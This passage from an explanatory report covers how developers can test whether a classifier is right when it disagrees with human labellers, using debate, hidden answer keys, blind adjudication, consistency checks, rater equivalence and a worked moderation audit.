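Limiting the length of explanations should reduce this effect, as it did for the constrained model, but would not make false claims easier to spot. Another precaution is to ask reviewers again later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A reviewer may also return to her earlier answer because she has forgotten a good reason for changing it, so a reversal would not prove the correction wrong.

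### Debate and critique

Reviewers might do better if they also heard the case against a correction. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. In critique, a model points out possible faults in an answer. Ye and colleagues cite work that supports both. Michael and colleagues (2023) reported that debate helps people supervise unreliable experts, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between more persuasive models lead to more truthful answers. McAleese and colleagues (2024) studied models as critics of code and found faults in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated "flawless".

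Persuasive skill can help a reviewer when both models have it, provided the truth is easier to defend. Giving both the same length limit would also stop one from winning by making more claims. But if both models share the labellers' mistake, neither may raise the point that would correct it.

A critic is most useful when it points out something the reviewer can check. In Shahidi and colleagues' study, the teacher reviewed failed code and named specific defects that the engineers had mostly missed. Four of the five claims that could be checked mechanically were correct. But the teacher already had the answer, that the code had failed, and the engineers never saw its comments, so the study doesn't show that a critic without the answer would have helped them.

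If a comment is sarcastic, one debater could quote the earlier post it mocks, and a moderator could read that post and see the joke. But if the debaters agree that the comment is a joke and disagree about whether such jokes do harm, the moderator has no similar passage to read.

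## Testing whether the learner is right when it disagrees

Testing a classifier against human labels counts every correction as an error. In the moderation example, a learner that is always right agrees with a single labeller on only 20% of the sarcastic comments. Agreement is even lower when the reference is the majority vote of several labellers.

| | Learner that is always right | Learner that calls all sarcasm harmful |
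|---|---|---|
| Agreement with one labeller on sarcasm | 20% | 80% |
| Agreement with a majority of five on sarcasm | 6% | 94% |
| Agreement with a majority of five on all comments | 90% | 99% |

Knowing how often the labels are wrong doesn't solve the problem. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, give the example of a classifier that agrees 90% of the time with labels that are themselves right 90% of the time. It could be right on every item, or on only 80% of them. With two categories, a classifier is right when it agrees with a correct label or disagrees with a wrong one, so

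accuracy = agreement + label error rate − 2 × shared mistakes

where "shared mistakes" is the share of items on which the classifier repeats a wrong label. A single moderator is wrong 17% of the time. The learner that calls all sarcasm harmful agrees with a moderator on 89% of comments, so its accuracy could be anything from 72% to 94%. For the perfect learner, which agrees on 83%, the range is 66% to 100%. The ranges overlap, and only the number of shared mistakes, which the labels don't reveal, would show which learner is better.

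Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, try to compare a model's accuracy with the average labeller's without an answer key, using two bounds. The average labeller's accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement between labellers, counting each labeller's perfect agreement with themselves. A model's accuracy is at least its agreement with the labellers' combined answer. If the model's lower bound is higher than the labellers' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average labeller. Xu and colleagues conclude that some models that judge sentiment, and some that judge whether one sentence follows from another, had probably passed this test.

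The lower bound on the model's accuracy assumes that where the combined answer is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. A learner that shares its teachers' errors violates this assumption. With five moderators, the upper bound on people's accuracy is 92%, and the lower bound for the learner that calls all sarcasm harmful is 99%, but that learner is actually right 90% of the time. If sarcasm made up 40% of the comments, this learner would be slightly less accurate than a moderator (60% against 62%) and would still pass the test.

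A better test needs information from outside the labels.

### Hiding answers that exist

The most reliable test uses a task whose answers somebody already knows. The developer hides the answers, collects labels from people who know less, trains the learner on those labels alone, and scores it against the hidden answers. For instance, crowd workers could label medical cases while the confirmed diagnoses stay hidden. Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments used this design with small models in place of people.

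The most useful score is the share of disagreements in which the learner was right, calculated separately for each kind of item because an overall score can hide shared mistakes.

The labellers must also make the kind of mistake the developer is worried about, and the learner must have enough information to do better. If the learner knows no medicine, for example, we learn little about the training method from its failure on medical questions. Nobody should use the hidden answers to decide when to stop training or how much weight to give the learner's own predictions, because a developer without an answer key couldn't do that.

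To test whether moderators misread sarcasm, a developer could collect comments that their writers had marked as jokes, delete the marks and ask moderators to label the comments. The marks would then show which comments the moderators had misread. But people who mark their jokes may joke differently from people who don't, and a joke can still do harm, so the marks are only a partial answer key.

The developer has to judge how far such a result carries over to questions without known answers. They can at least check whether it carries over between tasks with known answers, by choosing the method on some tasks and testing it on others that are harder or on a different subject. This can reveal a problem early, as when Lang and colleagues' estimate of what a model knows failed on maths.

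Success on a range of tasks is encouraging, but every test task has an answer that somebody was able to find. On tasks where nobody can find the answer, people may make different mistakes, and the learner may have read fewer corrections of those mistakes.

### Waiting for outcomes and paying for better evidence

Sometimes true labels are available only later or are too expensive to get for every item. In Resnick and colleagues' examples, they come from biopsies, surgery and long-term follow-up in medicine, from what later happens in forecasting, and from investigations in cases of suspected fraud. Resnick and colleagues advise developers to make every effort to get true labels, even if only for a sample.

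To find out whether the learner is more accurate than the labels, it is enough to sample the disagreements. Where the two agree, they are right or wrong together. With two categories, if the learner disagrees with a fraction d of the labels and is right in a fraction r of those disagreements, then

learner's accuracy − labels' accuracy = d × (2r − 1)

The sample should be random, because the outcomes that become known without follow-up can be misleading. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that when a suspect is in jail, nobody can check a prediction that they would commit another crime. Similarly, in radiology, if the radiologists call a region malignant and the learner calls it benign, a biopsy will probably settle the question. If only the learner calls it malignant, there may be no biopsy, so the developer has to arrange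 follow-up for some of these patients. Otherwise the audit would cover the learner's claims that the radiologists raised a false alarm, but not its claims that they missed a cancer.

For comments, better evidence might come from the rest of the conversation, or from interviews with the writer and the person the comment was about. This evidence can also be wrong, since a writer accused of abuse has a reason to say the comment was a joke.

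### Blind adjudication

When there is no outcome to wait for, better-informed people can judge the disagreements. They shouldn't know which answer came from the learner, because they may trust or distrust machines in general. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of disagreements, and mix in some items on which the learner and the labellers agree, so that the judges can't assume every item is disputed.
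2. Present the possible answers in the same format and in random order, without the learner's explanation.
3. Give the judges information that the labellers lacked, such as the whole conversation, and more time.
4. Have at least two judges decide each item separately, and let them answer "cannot tell" or "both are defensible".
5. Include a few items with known answers, to measure how often the judges themselves are wrong.

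The third step matters most. The judges have to be better informed about the particular kind of item in dispute, and general expertise may not be enough. Withholding the learner's explanation prevents it from persuading the judges of a wrong answer, but also removes a helpful pointer to evidence. One compromise is to record the judges' verdict both before and after they read the explanation.

On questions of grammar or morals, the judges can only report which answer competent people prefer after reconsidering, so the developer should include the original labellers among the judges. If well-informed judges remain evenly divided, the developer should not count the model's disagreement with the labellers as a correction.

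### Checking whether the answers fit together

Someone who can't tell whether any single answer is right may still be able to show that two answers can't both be right. Fluri and colleagues build tests on this. Each test is a rule of the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

If the questions x are related in a way that people can verify, the correct answers y must follow a corresponding rule. For example, a country's chance of winning the World Cup cannot be higher than its chance of surviving the group stage. When a model's answers break a rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the rule doesn't show which.

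Researchers checked whether Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, evaluates chess positions consistently. In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), these changes moved Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% after that move was played. An amateur could find these mistakes without being able to judge the positions.

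The language models available in 2023 did much worse. In 10.9% of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them, it denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

Removing one kind of inconsistency doesn't necessarily remove others. When researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, the rate of large inconsistencies between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the rate of large differences between answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Random testing can also miss rare failures. For the chess engine Leela, a targeted search for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

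A moderation team could check that a classifier gives the same verdict after a harmless rewording, and that adding a threat never changes the verdict from "harmful" to "harmless". These checks take little effort and need no expert. But a classifier that labels all sarcasm harmful could pass both, because it applies the wrong standard consistently. The team could expose this error by checking that a sarcastic comment gets the same verdict as a plain statement of what its writer meant, but someone who understands the sarcasm would have to write the plain statement.

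Consistency checks are better at rejecting a disagreement than at confirming one. If rewording a disputed comment changes the learner's answer, its disagreement is weak evidence that the label is wrong. Developers should run the same checks on the labellers, who may be no more consistent than the learner.

### How many raters a classifier is worth

Claims that a classifier outperforms people often depend on how the people's answers were combined. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* describes a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with emotions. Five people tagged one comment, by someone pleased that a long wait was over, and no two chose the same set of emotions. "Approval" was the only emotion that two of them chose, so it counted as the correct answer. A model trained on such answers predicted them better than 87% of the annotators did. Kucharski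 concludes that at best it had learned the rule for combining the tags.

Resnick and colleagues propose a fairer comparison, called rater equivalence. It is the number of human raters whose combined judgement would score as well as the classifier. To calculate it:

1. Set aside one rater's labels as the reference.
2. Form panels of one, two, three or more of the other raters, and combine each panel's labels.
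3. Score the panels and the classifier against the reference, and average over many choices of raters.
4. Plot the panels' score against their size, and find the size at which it matches the classifier's score.

Panels should combine their labels as well as possible, or the classifier will look better than it is. Resnick and colleagues use past votes to predict the next one. If two "yes" votes and one "no" were followed by another "yes" 90% of the time on other items, the panel predicts "yes" with a probability of 0.9.

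By this measure, a classifier that detects personal attacks on Wikipedia was worth 7.63 raters after its probabilities were adjusted. One that judged the credibility of news events was worth 0.48, less than a single person. Reddit's votes on pairs of pictures predicted which one people would prefer about as well as 2.39 people did. The Reddit figure rose to 11.41 when the human panels used raw vote shares as their probabilities, so combining human labels poorly can greatly inflate the score.

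Rater equivalence is a good measure when the aim is to predict human opinion, but it ranks the wrong classifier higher when people share an error. Suppose we score the moderation learners by how often they agree with one moderator, and panels decide by majority vote with ties broken at random. The perfect learner then has a rater equivalence of about 2.4. The learner that calls all sarcasm harmful agrees with the moderator more often than a panel of any size does, so its rater equivalence is infinite.

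Scoring against people can put two classifiers in the wrong order even if most people are right about every item. Resnick and colleagues construct an example with three kinds of item:

| Kind of item | Share of items | Raters who say "positive" | Classifier A is right | Classifier B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly positive | 20% | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| Clearly negative | 40% | 10% | 60% | 80% |
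| Positive but hard to see | 40% | 54% | 80% | 50% |

Classifier A is right on 74% of items and classifier B on 64%. But when they are scored against the majority vote of three raters, A gets 63.1% and B gets 63.3%, so B appears slightly better. A's main advantage is on the hard items, where the raters' votes are close to random, so being right more often barely raises its score. B does better on the clear negatives, where the majority vote is nearly always right and almost all of its extra correct answers count. Against single raters, A leads by only 0.1 points.

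When labels are opinions with no single right answer, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a model against one rater at a time and averaging the scores, because a majority vote exaggerates the more common opinion. When there is a right answer but nobody has it, they find that no panel of raters is reliable, whatever its size. They think this situation is uncommon, because the truth usually comes out eventually or because the obvious errors matter most, but a developer faces it when trying to correct a mistake that most labellers make.

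### A comparison on moral content

In 2025, two papers by the same pair of researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether language models miss moral content that people see. The task was to say whether a text expresses concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity, not whether the text is morally right.

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) used more than 250,000 annotations of moral content, made by nearly 700 people on over 100,000 texts from Twitter, Reddit and the news. They treated each language model as one more annotator, then used a Bayesian version of the Dawid-Skene model to estimate the true answers and every annotator's error rates together. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the moral content, while people missed 52.7%. The models had a higher false alarm rate, at 16.1% compared with 10.1% for people. Skorski and Landowska concluded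 that people systematically under-detect moral content.

This conclusion assumes that each text has one true answer and that annotators make independent errors. People with a stricter idea of what counts as expressing a moral value could produce the same votes without missing anything. In one example, a Reddit comment asked whether France's president should get rid of "the Algerian dictator". Claude Sonnet 4 marked it as expressing care, fairness and authority, while none of the human annotators marked it as moral, and both readings are defensible.

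The method also lets a model influence the answers used to judge it. At the average error rates, a human "yes" multiplies the odds that a text has moral content by 0.473/0.101, or 4.7. A human "no" multiplies them by 0.59, and a model's "yes" by 5. One "yes" from the model therefore cancels "no" votes from three people. The news texts had only about 1.3 human annotations each, so the model often supplied one of two votes. With so few votes, the estimates depend heavily on the starting assumptions, including that annotators are right more often than not.

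*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025), published a month before the Bayesian study, counted a text as moral if any annotator had marked it. By this standard, it was the models that under-detected moral content. On Reddit comments about sanctity, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 69.5% of the positive cases, compared with 7.9% in the Bayesian study. A smaller classifier trained on labels made by the same rule missed 13.1%, though it raised far more false alarms. Most of the difference between Claude's two scores presumably comes from how each study defined the right answer.

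In a small adjudication in the Bayesian study, an independent expert reviewed selected posts in which a model had found much more moral content than people had, and agreed with the model in most cases. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one judge, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which answers came from the model. Because the posts all involved the same kind of disagreement, an expert with a broad definition of moral content would have agreed with the model nearly every time. A random sample that included posts where people saw moral content and the model didn't would have been a fairer test.

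### An audit of fifty disagreements

Suppose a developer runs a learner on 10,000 new comments and it disagrees with the human label on 2,000 of them. Better-informed judges, working blind, examine a random 50 of these disagreements and decide that the learner is right in 35, or 70%.

With a sample this small, the true share could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

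[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.70, n is 50 and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 56% to 81%. The whole interval is above one half, so on these disagreements the learner is probably right more often than the labels. Since it disagrees on 20% of comments, replacing the labels with its answers would raise accuracy by an estimated 20% × (2 × 0.70 − 1), or 8 percentage points. The interval allows anything from about 2.5 to 12 points.

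A learner can be right in most disagreements overall but wrong in most disagreements of one kind. Suppose it was right in 30 of the 32 disagreements about sarcasm but only 5 of the 18 about other comments. The developer should then accept its corrections on sarcasm and keep the human labels elsewhere, ideally after confirming the pattern on a new sample. Choosing the groups before seeing the verdicts is safer, because when many groups are compared, some will probably look good by chance.

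The interval is also valid only if the judges are right. Suppose that 30 of the learner's 35 correct answers are about sarcasm, and the judges misread 80% of it, as the moderators do. They would accept only six of those 30 answers, plus the other five, so the developer would conclude that the learner was right in 11 of the 50 cases instead of 35.

An audit of disagreements cannot find mistakes that the learner shares with its labellers. In the moderation example, the learner that calls all sarcasm harmful disagrees with the majority of five labellers on only about 14 of the 1,000 comments. It is right on eight of those, so it looks slightly better than the majority. But the learner and the majority are both wrong on about 94 other comments, which the audit would never check.

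The developer should therefore sample agreements as well. A random sample of 50 would contain about five of these shared errors, and the chance of drawing none is below 1%. But if only 1% of the agreements are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no errors, and finding none is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. No sample, however large, will reveal a mistake that the learner, the labellers and the judges all make.

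### Signs of a bad disagreement

A developer can't send every disagreement to expert judges. Several signs suggest that the learner, and not the labeller, has made the mistake:

- The disagreement disappears when someone rewords the item without changing its meaning.
- Disagreements cluster on something irrelevant to the question, such as length, punctuation or the writer's dialect.
- Nearly all of them go in the same direction, which may mean that the learner is just stricter or more lenient than people are.
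- Training again on the same labels from a different random starting point reverses the learner's answer.
- The learner gets similar items wrong when somebody knows the answers.
- The disagreements in which it is most confident are right no more often than the others.
- Judges side with the learner only after reading its explanation.
- The original labellers see the missing context and still keep their answer.

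None of these signs is conclusive. A learner that understood sarcasm would show at least one of them, because all its corrections would change "harmful" to "harmless". It might show a second if the moderators read the whole conversation and still missed the joke. Judges should review a disagreement that shows several of these signs before anyone uses it to change a label.
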